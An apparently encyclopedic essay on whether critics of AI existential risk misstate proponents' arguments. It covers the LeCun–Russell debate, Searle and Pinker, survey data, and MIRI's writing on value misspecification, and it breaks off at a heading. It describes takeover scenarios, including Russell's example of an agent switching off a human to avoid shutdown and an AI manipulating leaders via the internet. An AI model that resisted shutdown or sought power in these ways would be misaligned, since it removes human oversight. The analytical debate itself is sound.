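# Charges that critics of AI existential risk attack positions no proponent holds

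## The case for AI existential risk and what counts as misstating it

AI existential risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Proponents, including philosophers, computer scientists and the heads of some AI companies, argue that the risk is large enough to demand action, though they disagree widely about its size. Critics say their case is wrong, weak or badly made.

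Proponents and critics also disagree about what the case for AI existential risk is. Proponents often complain that a critic has refuted a claim nobody makes. Critics reply that somebody did make it, that the real claim is too vague to pin down, or that proponents change it as soon as someone refutes it. The proponents' complaint is hard to judge, partly because the case exists in many versions and partly because "nobody makes that claim" can mean several different things.

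### The basic case and its holes

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts outlines the argument in three steps. It concerns AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. First, such systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they will act to bring about particular outcomes. This is because goal-directed systems are useful and profitable, training may produce them even when nobody intends it, and a system with some goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. Second, their goals will by default be bad for us, about as bad as an empty universe. Nobody has a usable way to point a machine at what people value, or a dependable way to give it any particular goal, and a wide range of goals would give a system reason to take control of resources. Third, the systems will be able to prevail,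 either fast, by inventing technologies or improving themselves, or slowly, by gathering power and wealth until people have little left. Together, these steps lead to a future that machines control and that people would find worthless.

Grace wrote this argument down to look for holes, and she found many. A machine might reliably tidy a house by following a huge set of reflexes, with no tendency to look for strange new ways of tidying. Its values might differ from a given person's no more than another person's do. Even if its goals conflict with ours, taking over may not be a worthwhile way to achieve them. Grace gives the example that she would like some good romance but does not think taking over the universe is the way to get it. She also doubts that individual intelligence brings as much power as the third step requires. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of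 water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans because of what other people have discovered and built. The argument also works much the same way if one replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout, yet few people expect corporations to end humanity. Anyone who replies that corporations consist of people, or are not intelligent enough, has to add that distinction to the original argument.

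She concluded that AI existential risk is "a reasonable concern", but she could not see how one would come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. These objections show that a critic can challenge the basic case without misstating it, since each disputes a premise that the outline contains.

### Straw men and their relatives

In the textbook version of the straw man, someone distorts an opponent's position and then refutes the distortion. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey illustrate it in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) with a dispute about job interviews at a philosophers' convention. One speaker proposes amending the system because it is expensive and stressful, and the other replies that abandoning it would be a mistake.

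*Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) added a form of the fallacy that doesn't require distorting any particular argument. In this form, called the weak man, a critic attacks a weak position that some opponent does hold as if it stood for all of them. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008) explains that selecting a relatively weak opponent to answer can misrepresent the strength of the opposition as a whole. In *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander gives the example of an atheist who argues against religion by describing the Westboro Baptist Church, a congregation that pickets soldiers' funerals. The description may be perfectly accurate, but most religious people are still entitled to feel that the atheist has not answered them.

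In a hollow man argument, the arguer makes up a silly view, attributes it to "some people", and refutes it. Aikin and Casey treat the phrase "some say" as the usual sign, since it names nobody who could deny holding the view. In writing about AI, a similar sign is a critic attributing a view to "the doomers" without quoting anyone, because readers then can't check whether anyone holds it.

None of these moves is always a fallacy. A teacher may exaggerate a pupil's mistake so the pupil can hear it, and a debater may refute a bad argument because many people believe it. Aikin and Casey think such a move is wrong when someone uses it to end the discussion too early and to portray the other side as not worth hearing. So a critic does nothing wrong by refuting a poor but popular argument for AI existential risk, as long as the critic presents it as poor but popular.

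To steelman a position is to do the reverse, and build the strongest version of it, whether or not anyone holds it. The earliest example in Word Spy's entry for *steel man* is a 2003 post on the message board of the James Randi Educational Foundation. The entry also quotes a 2011 post defining the term on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk has taken place. Suppose a neighbour opposes a new cycle lane because cyclists are rude. Someone who steelmans the neighbour answers a better objection, such as that the lane would hold up ambulances. This is often a courtesy, but it can be unfair to third parties. Aikin and Casey, who call the practice iron manning, describe a television interview in which the American politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, and the interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly said that he had. A blogger then accused Stahl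 of dishonesty and defended Cantor by arguing that taxes fell on balance under Reagan, which was a much better claim but not the one in dispute. By improving Cantor's position afterwards, the blogger made Stahl's accurate criticism look like an attack on a straw man. Critics of AI existential risk face the same danger when proponents restate one another's older arguments in better form.

Critics have a matching complaint, the motte and bailey, in which someone makes a drastic claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it after a medieval castle, whose inhabitants lived on open land (the bailey) and retreated under attack to a fortified tower (the motte). For example, a shopkeeper's sign promises that a herbal tea cures colds. When a customer objects, the shopkeeper says only that a hot drink is soothing, but leaves the sign up. In a 2014 post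 on the blog Practical Ethics, Shackel insisted that a motte and bailey is a doctrine, meaning a body of claims, rather than a single bad argument. On his view, one can therefore criticise a group for it even when some members hold the modest claim and others the drastic one. People who warn about AI are divided in this way, but Shackel's point applies only to those who declare their adherence to one doctrine. Two proponents who argue from different premises to different conclusions may simply disagree with each other.

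### Four meanings of "no proponent holds this"

In *The Straw Man Straw Man*, a post on his blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that whether it is fair to criticise a side for a view depends on how many of its adherents hold it. He distinguishes positions that no adherent holds, that some hold, that many hold and that most hold. Only a position that no adherent holds is an outright straw man. In the other cases, the critic is at fault only if they overstate how common the position is, or attribute to the best adherents what only the rank and file believe. The complaint that "no proponent holds this" conflates several of these cases and adds one that counting adherents cannot settle.

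The charge that no proponent holds a position may mean that no proponent has ever stated it. This is the strongest version of the charge and the easiest to test, since one dated quotation refutes it, provided that the speaker was a proponent and that the words in context mean what the critic said they mean. It is harder to prove, because a proponent can only search the record and report finding nothing, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

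The charge that no proponent holds a position may mean that no proponent holds it now. In that case, a quotation from fifteen years ago doesn't rebut the charge. The relevant evidence is when proponents last asserted the claim, and whether those who once asserted it have withdrawn it rather than just stopped mentioning it. Grace guesses that one well-known argument from 2009 fitted the way people then expected to build AI, and that its readers kept the conclusion without revising it for deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. If proponents have changed their view, a critic who attacks the old one is out of date, but not necessarily wrong about what they used to think.

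The charge that no proponent holds a position often means that no careful proponent holds it. To test this, one must identify the careful proponents without considering whether they make the claim; otherwise the charge is true by definition. The LessWrong post *what are the limits of the weak man* suggests ranking arguments by how defensible they are and by how representative they are of the people who hold the conclusion. For evolution, the two scales are easy to reconcile, because a poll of biology professors would filter out some believers' mistaken idea that individual animals evolve during their lives. With other views, the strongest arguments belong to a handful of people and have little to do with why everybody else believes. The post quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who doubts that many Christians came to their faith by reading Augustine. For AI existential risk, the fair test would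 be to fix a list of serious proponents in advance, read what they wrote, and then, as Caplan recommends, measure how common the claim is among everyone else. Both sides can be right, since the careful proponents may never have made the claim and the critic may have been answering the thousands who did.

Finally, the charge may mean that some proponents make the claim but the case does not rest on it. Checking this requires removing the claim from the argument and seeing whether the conclusion still follows, and how strongly. Quotations and surveys cannot show this. The case rests on a claim if the argument would fail or be much weaker without it. Grace's third step, for example, requires only that AI systems could take control either quickly or gradually. A critic who shows that no machine could overpower humanity within days has refuted something proponents have said, but the step still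 holds if a gradual takeover is possible. The same refutation does more damage to a proponent whose near-certainty of disaster depends on a fast takeover leaving no time to correct mistakes. Whether the case rests on a claim therefore depends on whose argument is being examined and how high a probability that argument has to support.

In actual disputes, people shift between these meanings. A proponent says that nobody ever believed a claim, the critic produces a quotation from someone who did, and the proponent replies that the case never depended on it. That reply may well be correct, but the original statement was still false, and proponents are more likely to be believed about what their argument depends on if they admit that first. The critic has shown that someone made the claim, but not yet that it matters if the claim is false.

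### Why the charge comes up so often

Straw men work only on people who do not know what the opponent really thinks. *Straw man* (Aikin and Casey, 2017) observes that the only way to detect a misrepresentation is to know the correct representation. There is no agreed text that sets out the case for AI existential risk. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which criticizes that case, makes the same complaint, and which text it ought to answer is itself disputed. Even Grace, who knows the proponents well, could cite only "countless conversations in the AI risk community, and various reading" for her outline of the basic case.

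The literature on AI existential risk spans more than two decades of forum posts, interviews, papers and books, and it contains several distinct arguments. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) identify two influential ones in *Artificial intelligence*, a review for a philosophy journal. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from the same year, lists ten, with sources dating from 2001 to 2024. Several of the ten don't depend on machines having bad goals. In one, AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and makes them available to more people. In another, it gives some people the power to bring about a future that the rest would consider catastrophic. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) offers what he calls an "ultra-minimal" case, that uncertainty with such high stakes warrants caution and research. Refuting the first step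 of Grace's basic case would weaken that case considerably but would do very little to Chappell's.

Even sympathetic compilers have trouble saying who believes what. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, names people who have discussed the argument favourably for most of the ten, but names nobody for two of them. It adds in a note that Nathan Young, who worked on the list, was 80 per cent confident that each person named would have endorsed the argument at the time. One reader of the LessWrong copy commented that they were worried about AI and that none of the ten arguments explained why very well. That comment would have looked like evidence of a straw man if a hostile critic had drawn up the list.

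Disagreement among proponents about p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, adds to the confusion. Their estimates run from about one per cent, which some consider enough to require action, to the near certainty of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AI Impacts reports that the median answer in groups such as AI researchers and forecasters is often between 0.4 and 5 per cent. A critic who attacks the belief that AI will almost certainly kill everyone describes some proponents accurately, but the attack is a weak man if it is offered as an answer to all of them. Others decline to give a number. The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the risk very seriously, but in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) he calls the "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept, because the outcome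 depends on choices people have yet to make.

Nielsen also gives a reason why the case tends to lack detail. The most convincing argument for extinction would describe a concrete way to cause it, and publishing that description would make extinction more likely. Also, a route that a human can describe in full doesn't require superhuman intelligence. Proponents therefore leave steps out, and critics dismiss what remains as vague. A critic who wants something definite to refute has to supply steps that no proponent wrote down, and the result looks much like a hollow man even when the attempt is honest.

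Proponents also have a motive to make this charge. Alexander describes an inoculation effect, in which people who have seen a terrible argument for an idea refuted are more likely to doubt the idea later, even when they meet much better arguments for it. If that is right, a critic who refutes a bad argument for AI existential risk can make it harder for proponents to persuade people, even proponents who never used that argument and agree that it is bad. They would naturally protest that nobody serious believes the argument before checking whether anybody does.

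## Evil robots, conscious machines and other views proponents disown

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for AI existential risk, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk gave similar warnings to the press. Critics replied within months, and proponents complained that many of them had responded to the plot of a film rather than to the case for AI risk. Proponents say they don't hold that AI will turn evil, that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous, that a clever machine will want power as people do, or that the danger comes from robots. They also think critics miss their argument when they object that a truly intelligent machine would see that a destructive goal was foolish. Bostrom's book was already out when the critics below wrote, so readers can check each complaint against a text those critics could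 have read.

### Malice

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an article on Robohub, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it was a mistake to worry about "malevolent AI" in the next few hundred years. He called worry about AI that is "intentionally evil to us" pure fear mongering. He reasoned that a machine would need both an intention and an understanding of human motives to be evil towards people, and that deep learning supplied neither. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner made by his former company, does not distinguish a person it is about to bump into from any other obstacle.

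A week later MIRI answered similar remarks by contributors to the website Edge.org. "We don't think AIs will want to wipe us out," it wrote in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). It worried instead that wiping people out would help a machine achieve almost any goal. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more with more computers, and people might get in its way. Bostrom had used the same example in his book. MIRI also quoted an older line of Yudkowsky's, that the AI "does not love you, nor does it hate you", but can use your atoms for something else. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, likewise wrote in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* that the "real worry isn't malevolence, but competence".

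Brooks's article therefore fails as an answer to Bostrom, but Brooks did not name Bostrom. He said he was answering newspaper articles and famous people who worked in technology but not in AI, and some of those people did talk about films. NeuroLogica Blog's *The Future Threat of AI* (2014) quotes Musk telling CNBC, "There's been movies about this." Brooks was answering a popular version of the fear that people did express. MIRI conceded that the Edge contributors might be responding to arguments they had heard from others. It disowned those arguments only for itself and for Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which is a much safer claim than saying that nobody believed them.

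Brooks also had a real disagreement with Bostrom about how far off such machines were. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found experts no better than anyone else at making them. He concluded that everybody was guessing, and then he put dangerous AI centuries away. Sotala replied in a comment that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident that it is far off either. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) added that Bostrom did not think human-level AI was imminent. In a 2013 survey, the most cited AI researchers had given it even odds by 2050, and Bostrom thought they had put too little probability on later dates. Brooks had good reasons to doubt confident forecasts that it would arrive soon, but Bostrom had not made such a forecast.

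### Consciousness

John Searle, the philosopher who devised the Chinese Room argument against machine understanding, reviewed *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books* in October 2014. If the worry is a "maliciously motivated superintelligence", he wrote, then the malice has to be real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real". He argued that computers have no consciousness, and therefore no motives, so there is no real danger of their rising up and killing us. He asked why appropriate behaviour wasn't enough, and granted that it is for flying aeroplanes or winning at chess, but he thought malice was different.

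Searle's argument depends on the word "maliciously", but Bostrom's does not. Bostrom describes his definition of superintelligence as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a note that mentions Searle by name, he makes no assumption about whether a machine could have "true intentionality". MIRI quoted both passages and pointed out that Searle had mentioned neither. Searle's is the clearest straw man of the group because he was reviewing the book, whereas Brooks may never have read it.

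The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied almost at once in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), writing that Searle had things backwards because the danger lies in what a machine does. A driverless car can run someone over whether or not it has experiences. Searle accepted part of this, since he found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill everyone in sight. But he denied that machines could set out to do so on their own. On Bostrom's account, however, a machine could end up doing so by pursuing the goal its makers gave it in a way they had not foreseen. MIRI compared this to the trading software that lost Knight Capital $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 by efficiently doing something its programmers had not intended.

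A better objection, close to Searle's, is that a program without desires may have no goals either, and the argument for AI existential risk refers to goals throughout. Michael Shermer, writing in Scientific American in 2017, took the idea that computers will "want" to turn the world into paper clips to mean that they have emotions. Proponents invite this reading when they write about what an AI "wants" or, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro did, about "basic AI drives". The Future of Life Institute answers that a heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to its target. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the same argument more formally in a passage that a commenter quotes in *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), a discussion started by the forum user Forumite. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, and notes that systems with superintelligent outputs would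 transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

Consciousness would matter if only conscious systems could plan well enough to be dangerous. MIRI admitted it couldn't rule this out. If it were true, any dangerous machine would be conscious, which would give people a reason to care about its welfare but no obvious reason to feel safer.

### The urge to dominate

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, wrote on Edge in 2014 that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is a means of reaching goals, that the goals come from elsewhere, and that cleverness and ambition go together in people because natural selection produced both. He expanded the point in *We're told to fear robots*, which Popular Science adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He traced the fear to "a Nietzschean will to power" and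 compared it to a worry that jets, having surpassed eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They argued that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve. Female orangutans, they added, are clever but don't seek dominance, and among elephants the males fight for it because they compete for mates.

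Proponents already accepted Pinker's premise. MIRI told him it was glad he agreed with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that a system's intelligence and its goals are independent of each other. MIRI also wrote in 2015 that advanced AI need not become human-like, any more than a jet is bird-like. Bostrom and Pinker disagree about instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an agent reason to survive, acquire resources and remove threats. Pinker shows that a machine need not want power for its own sake, but Bostrom claims that it would have a use for power anyway. Pinker's point about primates and testosterone does not address that claim.

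Still, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis had said something like what Pinker attacked. In January 2015 he wrote on Edge that the machines we make will be "like us", "ambitious, hungry for power—both physical and computational". MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* reprints the passage. The last words suggest that he partly meant electricity and processors, and he goes on to compare such machines to corporations whose goals have drifted from their designers' intentions, which is close to Bostrom's worry. The quotation counts against the claim that no serious person ever compared AI's ambitions to ours, but it doesn't show that Bostrom or MIRI did.

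### Bodies

Brooks wrote that a successfully malevolent AI would need "dexterous hands and/or other tools that could out manipulate people". Pinker wrote that without human cooperation an AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who asks readers to imagine being a superintelligent AI that has just designed a faster chip to run on. Naam argues that the AI must still get the chip made, and that a chip factory takes energy, specialised equipment, materials from all over the world and a lot of time.

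The Future of Life Institute lists the fear of robots among its myths about AI and blames the press, which often illustrates the subject with red-eyed metal robots. According to the institute, a dangerous AI would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection" to make money on financial markets, manipulate leaders and pay people to work for it without their knowing the purpose.

Proponents do not fear the robot. But Naam's point doesn't depend on it, and challenges a premise they do hold, since the basic case requires that AI systems be able to prevail. The Institute responds to Pinker's condition, "without the cooperation of humans", by saying that the machine would have that cooperation. This may be right, but it doesn't make a factory any quicker to build. Naam's objection therefore counts heavily against a fast takeover, and much less against a gradual one in which companies build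 the factories themselves because the machine's designs make money.

### Foolish goals

By 2018 Pinker was criticizing more than the evil-robot scenario. The same article lists proponents' own examples of well-meant instructions that go wrong. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and one told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting". He says they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine but "so moronic" that they give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine that can transmute elements but wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He says such a system would be "artificially stupid", in a passage that ArtsJournal excerpts in *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*

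Pinker presents this as a new story that proponents took up once evil robots began to seem too kitschy. But the paper clips are in Bostrom's book, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, set out the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to Brooks and others on Edge. A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the rest to extreme values if that improves the objective even slightly. As Russell put it in the passage that MIRI quotes, "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." In Pinker's example, the objective includes the water level but not the town.

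Pinker's remark about the machine's stupidity conflates what it understands with what it cares about. Whether proponents ever claimed that AI would fail to understand people is a separate dispute. If, as Pinker himself says, "being smart is not the same as wanting something", then a machine could know that its makers would hate the result and still have no reason to stop. He replies that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", but this assumes the machine has the other goals, which somebody has to give it.

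LeCun's remark about human stupidity is a much better objection, because the argument for existential risk does depend on someone giving great power to a machine with a badly chosen goal. If developers always tested for bad goals and fixed them, those goals would do no lasting harm. LeCun and Russell ended up arguing in public about whether developers would do this.

### The exchange of September 2019

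When LeCun shared *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Facebook, a reader named Elliot Olds raised the argument the article had left out. He wrote that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist anyone trying to shut it down, because it couldn't make more money once it was off.

Russell then gave a formal example using a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions that lead, with certain probabilities, to new situations and rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee, and nothing in the example corresponds to hatred or a survival instinct. A human may switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy is to press the button. If the coffee is worth 1 and *p* is the chance that the human switches the agent off before it delivers, leaving the human alone is worth 1 − *p* on average, while pressing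 the button is worth 1, so pressing is better however small *p* is.

Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, asked for his response. LeCun accurately restated the argument that a robot "can't fetch you coffee if it's dead" and so will come to protect itself in order to fetch it. He said he understood the argument, and complained that Russell had called him stupid over it in a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article. So he had known the argument for at least two years when he co-wrote an article that never mentions it. *Don't Fear the Terminator* says it is answering the risk that "seems to worry people most", which may be true of the public. But it does not tell readers that a stronger version existed, and to that extent it attacks a weak man.

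LeCun objected that the stronger version assumed a fantasy world in which people could design superintelligent machines yet would be "ridiculously stupid" about the objectives they gave them. He argued that real engineers would build safeguards into the objective, as they put brakes in cars, and would keep a way to add more when something unexpected happened. He added that the robot would have no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee. Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, he said, and a second machine with similar computing power, built solely to stop it, would win because specialised machines beat general ones.

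Zador doubted that switching off the human was the best solution, since people might retaliate. In the arithmetic above, if pressing the button carries a chance *r* that people stop the robot, pressing is worth 1 − *r* and is the better choice only when *r* is smaller than *p*. In Russell's example, *r* was zero. Russell answered that he had described the best solution to the problem as he defined it. He was right on the point at issue, since one such example is enough to show that dangerous behaviour doesn't require a lust for power, though it can't show how often real machines would face such a choice. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field instead of killing anyone. Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

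Some of the misreading persisted. Soon after Russell said that the behaviour he feared had nothing to do with emotions, LeCun accused him of arguing that "emotions of survival" would inevitably lead to danger. But the critics mostly moved on to the real claim. LeCun argued that instrumental sub-goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate. This is an objection to instrumental convergence itself, but the evidence for it is thin. Orangutans show only that an intelligent creature can lack an urge to dominate, which the orthogonality thesis already allows. We can learn little from them about a machine that searches for the best way to achieve a single objective.

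Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell took this as proof of his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because bad side effects had appeared and the company had corrected them. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the two men disagree about whether the correction would come in time if the system were far more capable.

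LeCun came close to naming this central disagreement. He thought they agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. "Perhaps where we disagree", he wrote, is the risk of accidentally building a system whose objectives are badly designed, impossible to modify and powerful enough to threaten everyone. Bengio replied that misaligned objectives had done limited, local damage while the agents pursuing them were weak, but that as agents grow more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react. Zador agreed that value alignment was important and unsolved, and allowed that "killer robots" might be a metaphor for a wider set of frightening outcomes.

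A few comments had established that no one was predicting a machine with a lust for power. That settled very little about the risk, because LeCun had reasons for dismissing it that did not depend on the misreading. Russell still had to keep correcting it. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) opens with machines that "far exceed the human capacity for decision making in the real world". In October 2019 he told *New York Times* readers, in an article excerpted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), that the problem was not the Hollywood robot that "becomes conscious and decides to hate humans".

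### What AI experts know about the argument

Many AI researchers think the people worried about AI are the ones who misunderstand. *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* (Grace, 2017) reports that most of the 118 machine learning researchers surveyed attributed people's concerns about AI largely to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace points out that the question did not specify whose concerns, so it covered both Russell's worry about unconstrained variables and reporters' worries about "killer sex robots". The most common explanations were about how limited AI was at the time, and Grace suspected that many respondents assumed anyone worried about AI must expect the danger soon.

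Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at how much experts know about the case for AI existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers, mostly from Field's own fellowship programme. They rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read one of four short passages and rated the statements again.

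In Field's survey, 21 per cent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little. The abstract overstates their unfamiliarity by saying that only 21 per cent had heard of it. Still, 21 per cent is low for an idea so central to the case for existential risk. The less familiar respondents were with the concept, the more they tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Among those who knew the concept, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

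Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the data fit other explanations just as well. People who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it, and people who find it alarming sometimes become safety researchers, who were in the sample and already knew the terms. The readings offered a rough test, since one was an extract from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*. Respondents found it the most convincing of the four, but none of the passages clearly changed anyone's mind. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

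The survey is also weak evidence of misreading. Field did not ask respondents what proponents believe. Someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence hasn't misdescribed it, and may have dismissed the subject before encountering the term. People can also know the idea without knowing the term, and 51 per cent agreed that self-preservation and control drives "will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs. That wording is unfortunate, because Russell's coffee robot has no spontaneous drive. A respondent who rejected the statement might have been rejecting either Bostrom's claim or the one he disowns.

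The written answers are more relevant. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one expert answered that AGI (human-level or better AI) would "develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another said that the pressing risk was evil corporations, as opposed to "evil AI destroying humanity". Field printed only a selection, so it is unclear how common such answers were, but some experts evidently still thought they were being asked to fear the scenario shown in films.

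### Critics since 2025

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, repeats none of the old misdescriptions. The reviewer says that Yudkowsky and Soares fear "an indifferent optimizer", a superintelligent AI that would pursue alien goals relentlessly and eliminate people who interfered. The review does overstate the book's position when it says that AI research will "inevitably" produce such machines, since it also describes their plan for stopping the research.

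The review's main objection is to a premise that Yudkowsky and Soares do hold. They define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, and the reviewer thinks this builds the conclusion into the definition. The reviewer's examples are Google Maps, which predicts how long a journey will take but cannot drive the car, and markets, which both predict and steer without anyone fully understanding them, and have made people rich. The objection to the definition is fair, since no definition can show that a good predictor will act. But the basic case for AI risk requires only that somebody builds systems that do act, and companies are building them. The reviewer replies that the parts of these systems that set goals and plan are conventional, interpretable software. This is much less convincing, because developers also train the language models themselves to plan and carry out tasks.

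The film version still appears in journalism. Air Mail introduced Russell to its readers by saying that the biggest challenge of AI "isn't what the machines are thinking of us". The argument has shifted among researchers. Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in early 2026 that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives and desires. AI Artist in Process' *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) recasts his dispute with LeCun as being about optimisation pressure and control rather than whether AI should have goals. But Bengio's proposal concerns the first step of the basic case, that advanced AI will be goal-directed.

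## Did anyone claim that AI would fail to understand human values?

In 2018 Steven Pinker mocked the idea of machines causing disasters through elementary misunderstandings, but no machine at the time understood enough to test his point. That changed in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which gave sensible answers to everyday moral questions and usually did what people meant, even when they put it badly. Many people thought this refuted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose writers had spent years telling stories about wishes that go wrong. The writers replied that they had never expected AI to have trouble understanding people, and that the hard part was making it care about what people want.

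This is the best documented dispute about what proponents used to believe. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes MIRI's old texts at length, and the people he quoted replied in the comments. The post makes a narrower, historical claim than *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which Barnett later co-wrote and which attacks the case for AI existential risk as untestable.

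### What MIRI wrote from 2007 to 2017

Yudkowsky argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. In his example, your mother is inside a burning building and you are in a wheelchair, so you show the pump her photograph and set it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Every condition you add still allows other disasters, because you also care about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and countless things you didn't mention.

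The pump isn't sentient and doesn't accept English, so it can't misunderstand a sentence. The hard part is for the user to express what they want in a form the device can use. Yudkowsky also wrote that a genie is safe only if it shares the values that led you to make the wish, which is a point about what the genie wants.

Yudkowsky's dispute with Bill Hibbard came closer to the question of whether AI would understand human values. In 2001 Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building that recognition into more powerful machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and wouldn't be fooled by little pictures. In "Magical Categories" (August 2008), Yudkowsky answered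 that no set of training examples can fully define a category such as "good", and that the real problem of building a friendly AI was "one of communication".

This early text helps the critics most, because communicating a concept to a machine sounds a lot like getting the machine to understand it. But in Hibbard's design, the concept the machine learns in training becomes its goal, so it could later find out exactly what Hibbard meant by happiness and still keep making smiley faces.

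Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made that point in "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (September 2013). He asked why programmers couldn't just tell a young AI to adopt better values once it was clever enough to work them out. He answered that somebody has to write that instruction in code, and there is "no ghost in the machine" to know what the programmers mean by it. The programmers' imperfect grasp of human values would keep directing the system "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values".

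Soares's paper on value learning (2016) supports both sides. In the abstract he warns that a machine could be clever enough to understand what its designers want and still "not necessarily act as intended". Elsewhere in the paper he writes that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes in its 2017 version, also contains both ideas. It compares a misaligned machine to people who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. It then describes writing out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form as "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". MIRI hoped that machines could learn values instead, much as a program can learn from examples to spot cats in pictures even though nobody can write a rule for it.

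In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. "As fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," he said, explaining that Mickey's instructions had left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares divided the critical work into designing a good process for learning values and properly connecting the part of the machine that chooses actions to the resulting objective.

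### Barnett's argument

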